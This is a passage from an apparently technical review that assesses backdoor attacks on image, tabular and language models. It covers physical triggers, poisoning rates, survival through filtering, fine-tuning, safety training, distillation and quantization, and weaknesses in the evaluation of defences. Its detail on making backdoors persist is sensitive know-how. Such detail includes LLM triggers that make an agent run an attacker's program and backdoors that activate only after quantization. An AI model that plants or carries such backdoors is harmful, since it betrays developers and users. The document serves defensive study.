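When the attacker had only 10% of the data, the attack's success depended on the size of the dataset. On the smallest, a bank marketing dataset of 11,162 rows, the ASR for four types of model fell from 88–100% to 52–83%. On the three largest (about 285,000 to 11 million rows), it stayed above 99%. The 10% came from the victim's own dataset, so these results don't show how well the attack works when the attacker's data differ from the victim's.

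For the second test, they replaced a random quarter of the values in each test row without retraining the model. For the third, they simulated drift, a lasting change in the data. They altered a quarter of the columns in every test row and in a quarter of the training rows, then retrained the model from scratch. They replaced the values in categorical columns with the rarest category, and shifted and stretched the values in numerical columns. The table gives clean accuracy followed by ASR, both in per cent. Saint and TabNet are neural networks designed for tabular data.

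| Dataset and model | Original data | Altered test rows, no retraining | Drift, then retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, Saint | 85.74 / 93.38 | 69.80 / 96.26 | 84.08 / 99.43 |
| Census income, TabNet | 86.04 / 97.11 | 68.75 / 90.78 | 85.23 / 19.38 |
| Forest cover, Saint | 96.73 / 99.97 | 49.70 / 91.61 | 92.32 / 91.5 |
| Forest cover, TabNet | 94.54 / 99.99 | 63.07 / 98.68 | 92.24 / 24.29 |

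Tajalli, Koffas and Picek count the second test as a success for the attack because the ASR stayed above 90%. But 76% of the people in the census dataset belong to one of its two income classes, so always predicting that class would be more accurate than either network on the altered rows. A bank that noticed the drop in accuracy would probably stop using the model, and the attacker could then no longer use the backdoor.

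Retraining restored most of the accuracy. It also reduced the ASR to between 19% and 24% for TabNet, but left it above 91% for Saint. The paper suggests that regular retraining could remove backdoors over time, but these results support that only for TabNet. The drift was also artificial, since real columns rarely change all at once to their rarest value. A bank would need to test its own model before relying on retraining.

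Clean accuracy can mislead when classes are very unequal in size. In the credit card dataset that Tajalli, Koffas and Picek used, about 0.2% of transactions are fraudulent, so a model that never reported fraud would be about 99.8% accurate. For such data, a researcher should report both overall accuracy and how many of the rare cases the model detects.

They also suspect that this imbalance weakened their attack on TabNet when the target label was "fraud". The ASR was about 86% with 10% of the data poisoned, but 99.95% with 5%. More poison should not normally weaken an attack, and the other models showed no such drop, so chance variation between training runs is at least as likely an explanation.

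### Testing an attack on a grid of datasets

The grid that Chang and colleagues used is a good model for other tests, with some additions. A researcher could proceed as follows:

1. Choose at least three datasets for the same task, including one that differs substantially from the others, for example in its classes or resolution.
2. Use each dataset in turn as the surrogate data and as the victim's data. When both are the same dataset, give the attacker and victim separate halves.
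3. Prepare the trigger and the poison, or the finished model, using only the surrogate data. Then train or adapt the victim's model on the victim's data, using settings chosen without regard to the attack.
4. Train a clean model for each victim dataset, and measure its accuracy and its response to every trigger.
5. Repeat each combination several times with new random choices.

Three datasets and three repetitions require 27 attacked models and nine clean ones, so a researcher testing large language models might have to settle for one or two mismatched pairs.

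Each cell of the grid should show the ASR, the clean accuracy and the rate at which the model gives the target label to clean inputs from other classes. The cells on the diagonal, where the surrogate and victim data match, show what the attack can do under ideal conditions. The off-diagonal cells are the relevant ones for an outsider. To avoid counting backdoors in models that nobody would use, a researcher can set the ASR to zero wherever the loss of accuracy is too large:

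Usable ASR = ASR if A ≥ A₀ − d, and 0 otherwise

A is the attacked model's clean accuracy, A₀ is the clean model's clean accuracy for the same victim, and d is the largest accuracy loss the victim would overlook. With d set at 3 percentage points, the *BadBone* attack prepared on STL-10 keeps its ASR of 97.64%, while the ASR of the one prepared on faces drops from 79.26% to zero.

An average over the off-diagonal cells can hide a complete failure, so the worst case should be reported with it. For a paper that claims an attack works without the victim's data, the worst case is the lowest usable ASR off the diagonal. A company deciding whether it needs a defence should look at the highest usable ASR off the diagonal, because the attacker may happen to have chosen the surrogate data that works best against the company's model.

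## Whether the trigger works in cameras, scenes and processed inputs

Even if an attacker's data match the victim's perfectly, the trigger still has to reach the model in a form that activates the Trojan. Most experiments avoid this problem by using software to paste the trigger into the input. With a sticker on a road sign, a camera has to capture the sticker as part of a scene, and several programs then process the image before it reaches the model.

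### From the object to the model's input

Each step on the way damages some triggers more than others.

| Step | What happens to the image | Triggers most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Making the object | Printing changes colours and loses fine detail, and cloth folds | Exact pixel patterns |
| Lighting | Shadow and glare change brightness and colour | Triggers that depend on one colour |
| Distance | The trigger covers fewer pixels | Small stickers |
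| Angle | Flat objects look narrower | Printed sheets and patterns on clothes |
| Sensor | Dim light adds noise, and movement adds blur | Faint or finely detailed patterns |
| Compression | Formats such as JPEG discard fine detail | Faint noise spread over the whole image |
| Cropping | Everything outside the region of interest disappears | Objects beside the face or sign |
| Resizing | Neighbouring pixels merge | Single pixels and thin lines |

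Simple geometry shows how much distance and angle matter. A flat trigger near the middle of the picture has a width of roughly:

pixels = N × w × cos θ / (2 × d × tan(φ/2))

N is the width of the resized image in pixels, w is the trigger's real width, d is its distance from the camera, φ is the camera's horizontal field of view, and θ is the angle by which the trigger is turned away from the camera. With a 60° field of view and an image 640 pixels wide, a Post-it note 7.6 cm wide spans about 21 pixels at 2 metres, 4 pixels at 10 metres and 1.4 pixels at 30 metres. Turning the note by 60° halves these widths. At one or two pixels, it appears as a spot of colour with no visible pattern.

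Qian, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World*, measured several other effects separately. They attacked an object detector, a network that draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it. The trigger was a picture of a face placed on a person's body, and the backdoor made the detector miss that person. They tested an ordinary backdoor and one hardened by training on distorted triggers. The table gives ASRs, in per cent, on photographs distorted by software.

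| Distortion | Ordinary backdoor | Hardened backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1 | 81.0 |
| Strongest random noise | 48.1 | 66.8 |
| Moderate motion blur | 76.3 | 81.5 |
| Strongest motion blur | 10.4 | 15.4 |
| Heaviest rain | 69.4 | 76.3 |
| Colour saturation cut to 80% | 55.4 | 67.8 |
| Colour saturation cut to 20% | 25.4 | 45.1 |

Cutting the saturation to 80% had almost no effect on the detector's general accuracy, but the ordinary backdoor's attack success rate fell by 28 percentage points. An attack can therefore fail even when the system works normally. The success rates under heavy noise may be inflated, because noise alone makes the detector miss some people, as Qian and colleagues point out.

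### Seven objects on ten faces

Wenger, Passanati and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World*, tested everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. They used a phone to photograph ten volunteers indoors and outdoors, without a trigger and with each of seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, an outlined temporary tattoo, a filled-in one, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Of the 3,205 photographs, 535 showed no trigger.

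The researchers started from face recognition networks of three architectures and retrained only the last layers to recognise the volunteers. In the main experiment, a quarter of the training photographs showed someone wearing the trigger and were falsely labelled as the target person. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) followed by clean accuracy, both in per cent. Each figure is an average over ten networks, one targeting each volunteer.

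| Trigger | VGG16 | DenseNet | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot stickers | 100 / 98 | 96 / 90 | 98 / 90 |
| Sunglasses | 100 / 100 | 94 / 99 | 100 / 100 |
| Outlined tattoo | 99 / 99 | 95 / 92 | 99 / 90 |
| Filled-in tattoo | 99 / 99 | 95 / 93 | 99 / 90 |
| White tape | 98 / 98 | 81 / 94 | 95 / 97 |
| Bandana | 98 / 100 | 98 / 94 | 99 / 100 |
| Earrings | 69 / 92 | 85 / 63 | 58 / 89 |

Every trigger other than the earrings had an ASR above 90%, except white tape on DenseNet. But some of these backdoors would be easy to notice. The clean networks were 99% to 100% accurate, so the stickers and tattoos lowered ResNet50's accuracy by about nine percentage points. If a user overlooks a loss of at most 3 points, as in the earlier example of usable ASR, only ten of the 18 combinations of trigger and architecture without earrings pass, including sunglasses on all three architectures.

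Wenger and colleagues attribute the earrings' failure to their position. Maps of the image regions that most influenced the network's answers showed that it relied on facial features, and earrings hang beside the face. The tattoos worked despite being about as small, so size does not explain the failure. When the researchers used software to move the earrings to the middle of the face, the ASR on VGG16 rose from 69% to 99%. Moving the other triggers down to the neck lowered the ASR from 99% to 81% for the sunglasses and from 98% to 72% for the bandana.

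On DenseNet, sunglasses worn at the neck had an ASR of 100%, but clean accuracy was only 82%. Wenger and colleagues found that networks trained with triggers off the face also tend to misidentify people without the trigger as the target, probably because the networks associate the target with some facial feature in the poisoned examples. Such a network can have a high ASR even if the trigger has no effect. The 85% ASR for earrings on DenseNet, where clean accuracy was 63%, is therefore weak evidence that the earrings worked.

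Wenger and colleagues also blurred and compressed the test photographs and added noise to them, without changing the training data. Sunglasses and bandanas, the two largest triggers, kept working even under some distortions that made the network misidentify people without triggers. With some smaller triggers, the ASR and clean accuracy fell together. The researchers also used a different phone to film volunteers wearing the bandana in a new setting. The ASR on faces taken from these videos was 95%.

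The attacker may not need photographs of people wearing the trigger. Wenger and colleagues pasted pictures of sunglasses and a bandana onto clean training photographs, and the real objects then activated the backdoor about as often as the pasted ones. Gu and colleagues' test with a Post-it note relied on the same effect.

A backdoor triggered by a real object is more likely to activate by accident, because other real objects resemble the trigger. Wenger and colleagues photographed the volunteers in 26 common accessories that were not the trigger. More than half of these activated the bandana backdoor over 50% of the time, and hats and headbands were among the worst. Only one of 15 other pairs of sunglasses ever activated the sunglasses backdoor, because three volunteers wore ordinary glasses in the clean training data. Without those three people in the training data, all 15 pairs activated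 it every time. An attacker can reduce accidental activation by adding correctly labelled photographs of similar objects, but this did not eliminate it in the bandana experiment.

Wenger and colleagues used realistic triggers, but their dataset was tiny and the attack needed 15% to 25% of the training data to be poisoned, which is a very large share. With about 428 clean training photographs, that means roughly 76 to 143 poisoned ones. One person could easily take that many, but few companies would accept such a large part of their data from one person.

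A further experiment by Wenger and colleagues partly addresses this objection. They added the ten volunteers to a dataset of 65 public figures and used one of the public figures as the target. They poisoned only a quarter of the volunteers' photographs, so the poisoned share of the whole dataset was smaller. Sunglasses, the bandana and both tattoos still had ASRs of at least 97%, while dot stickers fell to 85% and white tape to 68%. In a few tests with up to 500 people, sunglasses and the bandana stayed above 95%.

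These results make sunglasses a credible trigger for someone who can add mislabelled photographs to a face recognition dataset. But the people who wore the triggers in the tests had also supplied the poisoned training photographs, so the experiments do not show whether a stranger could pass as the target by wearing the same sunglasses.

### Object detectors in moving scenes

A face recognition system usually receives a fairly close picture of one face. A detector in a car or a street camera has to find objects at many distances and angles, which makes a reliable trigger harder to design.

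Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Detector Collapse*, planted backdoors meant to disable a detector completely. When the trigger appears anywhere in view, the detector either reports large numbers of nonexistent objects or misses most of the real ones. The attacker controls the whole training process and poisons 10% of the images. For the physical tests, Zhang and colleagues divided viewing angles from 15° to 165° and distances from 1 to 5 metres into five zones each, and recorded 100 consecutive frames in each zone. The table gives success rates in per cent, with distances listed from nearest to farthest.

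| Varied condition and trigger | Zone 1 | Zone 2 | Zone 3 | Zone 4 | Zone 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angle, chessboard pattern | 16.62 | 67.45 | 93.08 | 65.59 | 15.40 |
| Angle, fixed picture of a basketball | 15.01 | 54.83 | 94.95 | 60.27 | 14.29 |
| Angle, real basketball | 58.45 | 84.96 | 91.53 | 86.32 | 60.03 |
| Distance, chessboard pattern | 54.09 | 82.79 | 31.72 | 4.86 | 0.00 |
| Distance, fixed picture of a basketball | 53.88 | 90.10 | 39.60 | 4.57 | 0.00 |
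| Distance, real basketball | 53.69 | 96.01 | 98.01 | 86.67 | 40.50 |

At the middle angle, all three triggers worked more than 90% of the time, but at the edges of the range the fixed patterns succeeded in only about one frame in six. Testing only the middle angle would therefore overstate how reliable the fixed patterns are. The drop fits the geometry, since a flat sheet seen at 15° to its surface looks only a quarter as wide as it does from the front. The fixed patterns also never worked in the farthest zone, which was only about the length of a room away. A car at 50 km/h covers five metres in less than half a second.

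Zhang and colleagues credit the real basketball's better results to their training method. They used an image generator to create many slightly different basketballs for the poisoned images, so that the detector would learn what a basketball looks like in general. They may be right, but the test changed both the training method and the trigger object. A ball looks round from every side, which would help at oblique angles whatever the training method. Testing the real ball on the detector trained with the fixed picture would have separated the two effects.

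#### A face on a T-shirt

Qian and colleagues made their trigger less sensitive to distance by scaling it to each person's size in the poisoned images. In tests on photographs, this gave an ASR of 85.9%, compared with 31% to 50% for fixed-size triggers. They then added the distorted-trigger training described earlier and printed the face on a real T-shirt.

Someone wore the T-shirt in nine phone videos, three shot in an indoor corridor, three on a rooftop in sunshine and three on a rooftop in rain. The hardened detector missed the person in 36% to 78% of frames, averaging 60% across the videos. A baseline backdoored detector missed the person in 3% to 22% of frames, and a clean detector in 0.6% to 5%. The clean detector's low rate shows that the backdoor caused nearly all the failures.

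The backdoor was noticeably less reliable in these videos than in the photographs. Rain did not seem to make the backdoor less reliable, since the three rainy videos had a higher average attack success rate than the three sunny ones on the same rooftop. But with so few videos, the person's distance and movements could easily explain this difference.

Qian and colleagues had more control in a simulated 3D world. At 2 metres, the baseline backdoor worked 92% of the time and the hardened one 100%. At 12 metres, the rates fell to 12.5% and 79%. Turning the person by 60° reduced the hardened backdoor's success rate from 100% to 29%, so the extra training helped much more with distance than with angle. All the percentages in this test are multiples of 1/24, which suggests that each comes from only 24 images.

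#### A person under an umbrella

The trigger in *CIS-BA* is an arrangement of two objects, a person with an umbrella held overhead. The attacker changes only the labels. A program searches the training data for people and umbrellas in the right relative position, and the attacker relabels each such person "stop sign" or deletes the label. In a public dataset of 118,287 photographs, this affected 1,779 (1.5%). The attack became unreliable below about 0.9%, so it depends on the victim's data containing enough suitable scenes.

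The test used nine phone videos. Six covered indoor light, backlight, shade and strong sun, with distances of up to 17 metres and views from every side. In these six, attack success rates (ASRs) on two detectors ranged from 95.7% to 100%. In the other three, the umbrella moved around and the people or umbrellas changed, and the ASRs ranged from 91.9% to 99.4%.

The table compares the conditions of the three studies.

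| Condition | Zhang and colleagues | Qian and colleagues | *CIS-BA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's control | Whole training process | Training data and method | Labels only |
| Physical trigger | Fixed pattern or real basketball | Face on a T-shirt | Person under an umbrella |
| Distance | 1 to 5 m | Varied | 1 to 17 m |
| Light and weather | Not varied systematically | Indoors, sun and rain | Indoors, backlight, shade and strong sun |
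| Success rate | 0% to 98% | 36% to 78% | 92% to 100% |
| Clean detector's rate on the same footage | Not reported | 0.6% to 5% | Not reported |

*CIS-BA* reports the highest success rates, assumes the weakest attacker and covers the widest range of distances. The success rates are high partly because the trigger is two large objects that the detector already recognises from many angles. The videos contain 17,100 frames, but this is less evidence than it seems, because at 60 frames a second they last less than five minutes and neighbouring frames are almost identical. The missing baseline rate matters for the version of the attack that hides people, since a clean detector might also miss someone under an umbrella at 17 metres. It matters little for the version that labels people as stop signs, because a clean detector would hardly ever make that mistake.

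The larger problem is that people uninvolved in the attack also carry umbrellas. On a rainy day, the detector would fail for almost everyone holding one overhead, and its owner would soon notice. The backdoor reduced accuracy on the standard test images by less than one percentage point only because few of them show people holding umbrellas this way. It also activated by mistake in up to 11% of the frames in one video where the umbrella was in the wrong position. The umbrella could suit a saboteur who wants a system to fail in the rain, but the T-shirt would be better for someone who wants to pass a camera unnoticed, even with a 60% success rate.

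### Pasted patches and photographed objects

Studies with real triggers are small because someone has to take the photographs. In *Natural Backdoor Datasets*, Wenger and colleagues avoid this work by relabelling public photographs. For example, relabelling pictures of a table with a pencil on it as "chair" makes the pencil a trigger.

The 16-backdoor competition network discussed earlier has both everyday objects and pasted patches as triggers. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that all four patches had attack success rates of at least 92%, while none of the eight everyday objects exceeded 43%. The two groups of figures come from different kinds of test image, so they aren't directly comparable even though both kinds of trigger are in the same ImageNet network.

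In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) describe how they built the network. For the patch triggers, they used software to paste a small picture, such as a smiley face, into one training image in 3,000. The patch covered about 8% of the image, and the software varied its colours, added noise, blurred its edges and chose a random position each time. For the object triggers, they used a program to find photographs that already contained the object, such as a fork, and changed the labels of about one training image in 1,500 for each object.

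They define the success rate for all triggers as the effect of inserting them into validation images (images kept out of training). This definition fits a patch, but a fork is already part of the photograph, so the objects' rates presumably come from validation photographs in which the program found the object. If so, some failures may be photographs in which the program mistook something else for a fork, or in which the fork is tiny, half hidden or unlike those in the training images. If forks are as common in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images as in the training data, the test would include only about 33 photographs of them, and an observed rate of 40% would have a 95% interval of roughly 25% to 57%.

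Even with this uncertainty, the gap between patches and objects is too large to be due to chance. The objects also had at least twice as many poisoned examples, so having too few does not explain why they worked less well. The patches probably worked better because every pasted smiley is nearly the same picture, while every fork is different. These patches never passed through a printer or a camera, so their high rates are little evidence of how well a printed smiley would work in a real scene.

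### Measuring trigger shift

Trigger shift is any difference between the trigger in the training data and the trigger that reaches the deployed model. In *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) showed that attacks with a fixed trigger can fail when its appearance or position changes, and they explored using this weakness as a defence.

Feng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Lilith*, turn the idea into a measurement. The poisoned training data contain a single trigger, A. At test time, the attacker uses variants that never appeared in training. With the notation used earlier, and counting only images from classes other than the target class:

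ASR on the training trigger = Pr[ f(T_A(x)) = t ]

ASR on unseen variants = average over variants v of Pr[ f(T_v(x)) = t ]

Trigger generalization gap = ASR on the training trigger − ASR on unseen variants, or 0 if this is negative

T_A(x) is an image with the training trigger added, and T_v(x) is the same image with variant v. A small gap means the backdoor tolerates the change.

Feng and colleagues designed an attack to keep the gap small. The attacker prepares it on surrogate data and controls only the poisoned examples in the victim's training. The triggers are faint patterns over the whole image. The table shows results for CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned.

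| Trigger at test time | ASR (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Training trigger | 99.5 | |
| Variants designed to affect the network like the training trigger | 97.1 | 2.4 |
| Random variants, keeping only those with a similar effect | 93.5 | 6.0 |
| Random variants of the same general form | 75.0 | 24.5 |
| Variants of a different form | 10.1 | 89.4 |

Feng and colleagues repeated the test with the designed variants on five datasets, five architectures and three poisoning rates. The gap was never more than 5.4 points. Older attacks mostly worked well with their own training triggers but lost more effectiveness when the researchers varied those triggers.

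Their explanation concerns the network's internal representation, the list of numbers that it computes from an image before scoring the labels. Images with the training trigger form a cluster in this representation. Suppose that, at the centre of the cluster, the target label's score leads the next best by γ, and that no score changes by more than L per unit of distance. At a distance ρ from the centre, the target's score can have fallen by at most Lρ and a rival's can have risen by at most Lρ. The target label therefore still wins if:

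2Lρ < γ

A variant can satisfy this condition even if it looks quite different to a person, which may explain why hats activated the bandana backdoor. A variant that looks similar may also fail to satisfy it. The condition cannot be used to predict whether a particular sticker will work, because Feng and colleagues do not estimate L, and an attacker could not measure ρ or γ in a victim's network.

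Testing only the exact training trigger can thus overstate the threat from an attack that fails as soon as the trigger changes. It can also understate the threat from an attack like *Lilith*, because a defender who finds and blocks the training trigger may leave many working variants. Feng and colleagues warn that removing one trigger may not reveal how much of the attack remains.

All their experiments were digital, and they did not print or photograph a trigger. The attack success rate (ASR) stayed high after compression, resizing, added noise, partial covering and changes in brightness. However, they let the attacker choose the trigger variants, whereas in a real scene the weather, camera and angle determine much of how a trigger looks. The 75.0% ASR for random variants may be a better estimate of how the attack would perform under changes the attacker doesn't choose, although the attacker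 had still defined the family those variants came from.

The gap depends on which variants go into the average, so a useful test weights them by how often the attacker would meet them:

Expected ASR = sum over conditions c of (share of attempts under c) × (ASR under c)

With the chessboard pattern in *Detector Collapse*, the expected ASR would be 93% for an attacker who can always face the camera and 52% for one who is equally likely to appear in any of the five angle zones. For the real basketball, the figures are 92% and 76%. The chessboard would therefore work about as well as the ball for a burglar at a front door, who can hold it straight in front of the lens. A pedestrian who wants to avoid detection by passing cars would need the ball, because they can't control the angle from which the cars see them.

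Text triggers don't pass through a camera, but people may shorten or reword them. The film-review backdoor described earlier often responded to shortened versions of its trigger sentence. A backdoor that depends on exact wording would fail more easily. Reese and colleagues report that triggers for large language models can also be abstract concepts or the context of a conversation. Rewording should rarely stop such a trigger, but an innocent user could set it off by bringing up the same subject.

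## Whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, filtering and inspection

A trigger can reach the deployed model intact and still do nothing, because the backdoor may have disappeared before release. The standard experiment stops straight after training, but a company that collects data or downloads a model also filters the data, removes duplicates and trains the model further before release. It may also compress the model or use it to train a smaller one, and a company that makes a chatbot trains it to refuse harmful requests. These steps have purposes unrelated to Trojan attacks, but any of them could weaken a backdoor, so a fair test includes them.

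### Filtering before training

*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model of the same name, illustrates how much an ordinary pipeline discards. The developers began with 252.6 billion web documents. Simple rules about length, symbols, repetition and spam phrases left 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion, or 3.8% of the original number. If poisoned documents survived at this average rate, an attacker who wanted 250 of them in the final dataset would need about 6,500 in the initial collection.

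The average could be far off for a particular attack. Deduplication would remove nearly all copies of one document posted 6,500 times, but most of 6,500 different, well-written documents might survive. In the simulated comment attack described earlier, Graf and colleagues found that 28.8% of pages with comments passed the rule-based filters. Of those, 40.4% passed the language filters, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality filters, so about 5.5% passed all three, the figure used in the earlier estimate. Adding a filter for duplicate documents made no difference, presumably because each comment was on a different page. The *Olmo 3* developers also removed repeated passages within documents, which might catch a comment pasted unchanged onto thousands of pages.

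Some filters pass poisoned text more often than clean text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested poisoned documents from two research attacks against the Gopher heuristic, a common set of quality rules. The poisoned versions passed more often than the clean ones because the attacks made short documents longer or replaced brief refusals with fluent answers. The study also ran 158 documents from Poison Fountain, a source of deliberately faulty text, through the filters behind FineWeb, a widely used public dataset. Of the 27 that passed, 23 (85%) contained defects, compared with 70% before filtering. The sample is too small to show that faulty documents pass more often than sound ones, but it gives no evidence that the filters preferentially remove faulty documents.

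Filters therefore reduce the amount of poison mainly by discarding most of the data, poisoned or clean. Many experiments on language models don't filter the poisoned documents. For example, Hu and colleagues added theirs to FineWeb after it had been filtered, so their success rates apply only to an attacker whose documents have passed the filters.

Developers of image models also augment their training data by flipping, cropping and recolouring images at random. A crop can cut off a trigger near the edge, so the network sees it less often. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that augmentation greatly weakened two attacks, though neither used a trigger. Augmentation could also strengthen a backdoor by teaching the network to recognise a trigger in many positions. Qian and colleagues hardened their backdoor in a similar way, by training on distorted triggers.

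### Fine-tuning and safety training

If no fine-tuning example contains the trigger, fine-tuning does not directly penalise the attacker's output, so the backdoor fades only if the weights it depends on change for other reasons.

The BadNets experiments of 2017 included an early test of whether a backdoor survives retraining. The researchers took a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs, kept the early layers, which pick out visual features, and retrained the last three layers on clean Swedish signs. They did the same with a US network that had no backdoor. The table shows the percentage of Swedish signs each new network classified correctly.

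| Starting network | Signs without the trigger | Signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7 | 70.2 |
| Backdoored | 74.9 | 61.6 |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points and the clean network's by 2.5, so part of the backdoor survived retraining. But the retrained network still classified most triggered signs correctly, whereas a similar backdoor had cut accuracy on triggered US signs to 1.3% before any retraining. The researchers also aimed only for wrong answers, not a particular label, so the remaining effect would have been of little use to an attacker who needed a stop sign to be classified as a speed-limit sign.

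Language models go through much more training after the stage at which an outsider could poison them. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, trained models of 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. They then used clean data to turn the models into chatbots through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers, and direct preference optimisation, in which it learns to favour the better of two answers. The attacker knew nothing about this later training.

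They tested four attack goals:

| Goal | Trigger | Did an effect persist? |
|---|---|---|
| Produce gibberish | Yes | Yes, for up to 100% of prompts |
| Repeat the private text in the prompt | Yes | Yes |
| Comply with harmful requests | Yes | No |
| Prefer one product, or believe a false fact | No | Yes |

Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that three of four attacks persisted. One of those three, the attack on beliefs, has no trigger and so isn't a Trojan by the definition used here, which means that two of three Trojan attacks persisted. The paper also counted an attack as persistent if it had any measurable effect compared with a clean model, a much lower standard than reliable control. The gibberish attack met a higher standard. It persisted even at a poisoning rate of 0.001%, and without the trigger the poisoned models produced no more gibberish than clean ones.

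The harmful-request backdoor probably failed because safety training targets that behaviour, whereas developers don't usually train models to avoid producing gibberish or copying prompts. The experiment may also have made safety training look more effective than it usually is, because the harmful requests in the poisoned data came from the same public collection as the safety examples. Hubinger and colleagues had earlier found that such training did not remove backdoors planted by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, but Zhang and colleagues question whether an attacker would have that kind of access.

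Hu and colleagues added a third stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for correct results. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent run the attacker's program. The table gives their largest model's ASR, in per cent, after each stage. A prompt counts as a success if any of 32 attempts worked.

| Trigger | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
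|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary file path | 92.0 | 91.3 | 92.7 |
| Rare string | 13.1 | 13.8 | 10.5 |

The later stages hardly changed either backdoor. The ASR was low before fine-tuning and rose during it, because the model had to learn the format of a conversation before it could act on the trigger. A developer who tested the model only after pretraining could therefore have missed the backdoor. Because a step can make the attack stronger, survival can't be estimated by multiplying a separate loss for each step, and the ASR has to be measured on the finished model.

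Their controls rule out some other explanations, since clean models never produced the malicious command and poisoned ones produced it in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. The poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general tests after pretraining and the clean one 58.3%, so ordinary performance did not reveal the backdoor. But persistence depended heavily on how the attacker wrote the poisoned documents. With another style, the file-path trigger worked on only 3.2% of prompts. The payload was also fixed text, and Hu and colleagues leave open whether behaviour that must adapt to each situation would last as well.

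When developers fine-tune a model repeatedly, they try to keep it from losing earlier skills, for example by mixing old training examples with the new ones. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) found that these methods can preserve a backdoor too. The attacker in that study acts only before the model's release and does not know what later users will train it to do. The attack was designed to persist, so the result is weak evidence about ordinary backdoors, but it shows that several rounds of clean fine-tuning do not guarantee removal.

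### Distillation and compression

A backdoor can pass from teacher to student during distillation only if the teacher's outputs reveal something about it, and a language model with a rare trigger behaves normally on nearly all text. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* (2025) reports that existing backdoors do not reliably pass between language models this way. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) attributes the failure to triggers being so rare in the training text that the student is never trained on the behavior they cause.

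An attacker can make a backdoor more likely to survive distillation by designing it for that purpose. *Pay Attention to the Triggers* describes such backdoors, which achieved an attack success rate of up to about 60% in student models. Their triggers combine words that are common individually but rarely appear together, so that the student's training text contains the individual words. The attacker also has to persuade a developer to use the backdoored model as a teacher.

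Even when a student shows the attacker's behaviour, it may not have the same backdoor. *Inherited or Learned?* (2026) examines teachers that refuse to answer when a prompt ends with a particular string. A student might learn to refuse after that string, or after any odd ending. The study measures the difference as:

Selectivity = refusal rate with the exact trigger − average refusal rate with the control endings

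If a student model refuses 90% of prompts with the trigger and 85% of prompts with other unusual endings, its attack success rate is 90%, but its selectivity is only 5 percentage points, and ordinary users would soon notice the refusals. The study used three model families and 3,000 distillation prompts, of which 150 (5%) contained the trigger. This helps show what a student learns, but a developer who did not know the trigger would be unlikely to include it that often.

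Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, typically 8 or 4 instead of 16 or 32, to save memory. The evidence suggests that backdoors often survive the rounding, although it could erase those that depend on small changes to the weights. In *Quantization Blindspots* (2025), the attack success rate stayed above 90% at every precision tested, and 8-bit models kept the original rate of over 99%.

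In the same study, 8-bit quantization defeated only one of the five defences tested, Neural Cleanse, which searches for a small pattern that pushes many inputs towards one label. Neural Cleanse found the backdoors in the full-precision models but missed them after quantization. The other four defences had already failed at full precision, so the study's claim that quantization "neutralizes" all five overstates the effect.

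*TrojanMaxxing* (2026) found a less favourable result for attackers. The study planted backdoors by editing the weights of models that process images and text. One of the two models for reading text in images kept an ASR of 96% after 4-bit quantization. At 8 bits, the backdoors in both text-reading models stopped working and the models broke down on clean inputs, where their scores for agreement with the unedited models were 0.39 and 0.02. The unedited models worked at both precisions, so the edits had made the weights fragile. The study correctly concludes that quantization is not a reliable defence, but a developer who quantized one of the broken models would throw it away, so the attack would still fail.

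Some backdoors are designed to activate only after quantization. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks and its Applications* (2026) replicates one such attack, in which the attacker trains the model so that the backdoor is inactive at 32 bits and rounding activates it. At 8 bits, the attack success rate was above 90%, about as high as that of an ordinary backdoor. A company that inspects only the original file can therefore miss a backdoor in the quantized model it deploys.

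### Defences that work only on easy data

Dedicated defences try to find poisoned examples, detect a backdoor in a trained model, or remove it. Their published results are often excellent but don't guarantee safety, because the tests are often limited. In the largest review of defence evaluation so far, Abad and colleagues read 183 papers published between 2018 and 2025. They found that 73% relied on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% used ImageNet-1K, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. About 5% reported how long the defence took to run.

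They then ran more than 3,000 experiments of their own with 16 defences (the body of the paper says 15), five attacks, four network architectures and three datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K). The completed runs took over 170 days of computing time. The table shows averages for six defences at a poisoning rate of 5%. Each cell gives the ASR after the defence, then clean accuracy, both in per cent.

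| Defence | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-1K |
|---|---|---|
| PDB | 22.0 / 62.2 | Did not finish |
| NAD | 20.5 / 61.8 | 50.0 / 0.1 |
| I-BAU | 25.9 / 38.6 | 4.4 / 1.7 |
| Spectral Signatures | 79.6 / 55.0 | 97.7 / 15.5 |
| BadExpert | 87.9 / 82.2 | 69.0 / 76.9 |
| Metasift | 47.5 / 12.2 | 0.5 / 71.1 |

Without a defence or an attack, the networks averaged about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-100 and 69% on ImageNet-1K. On MNIST, PDB and NAD kept accuracy between 92% and 99% and reduced the ASR to between 10% and 18%. They were still among the better defences on CIFAR-100, but on ImageNet-1K NAD reduced accuracy to the level of random guessing among 1,000 classes, and PDB did not finish within the ten hours allowed. I-BAU achieved a low ASR on ImageNet-1K, but it also left the network useless, with an accuracy of 1.7%.

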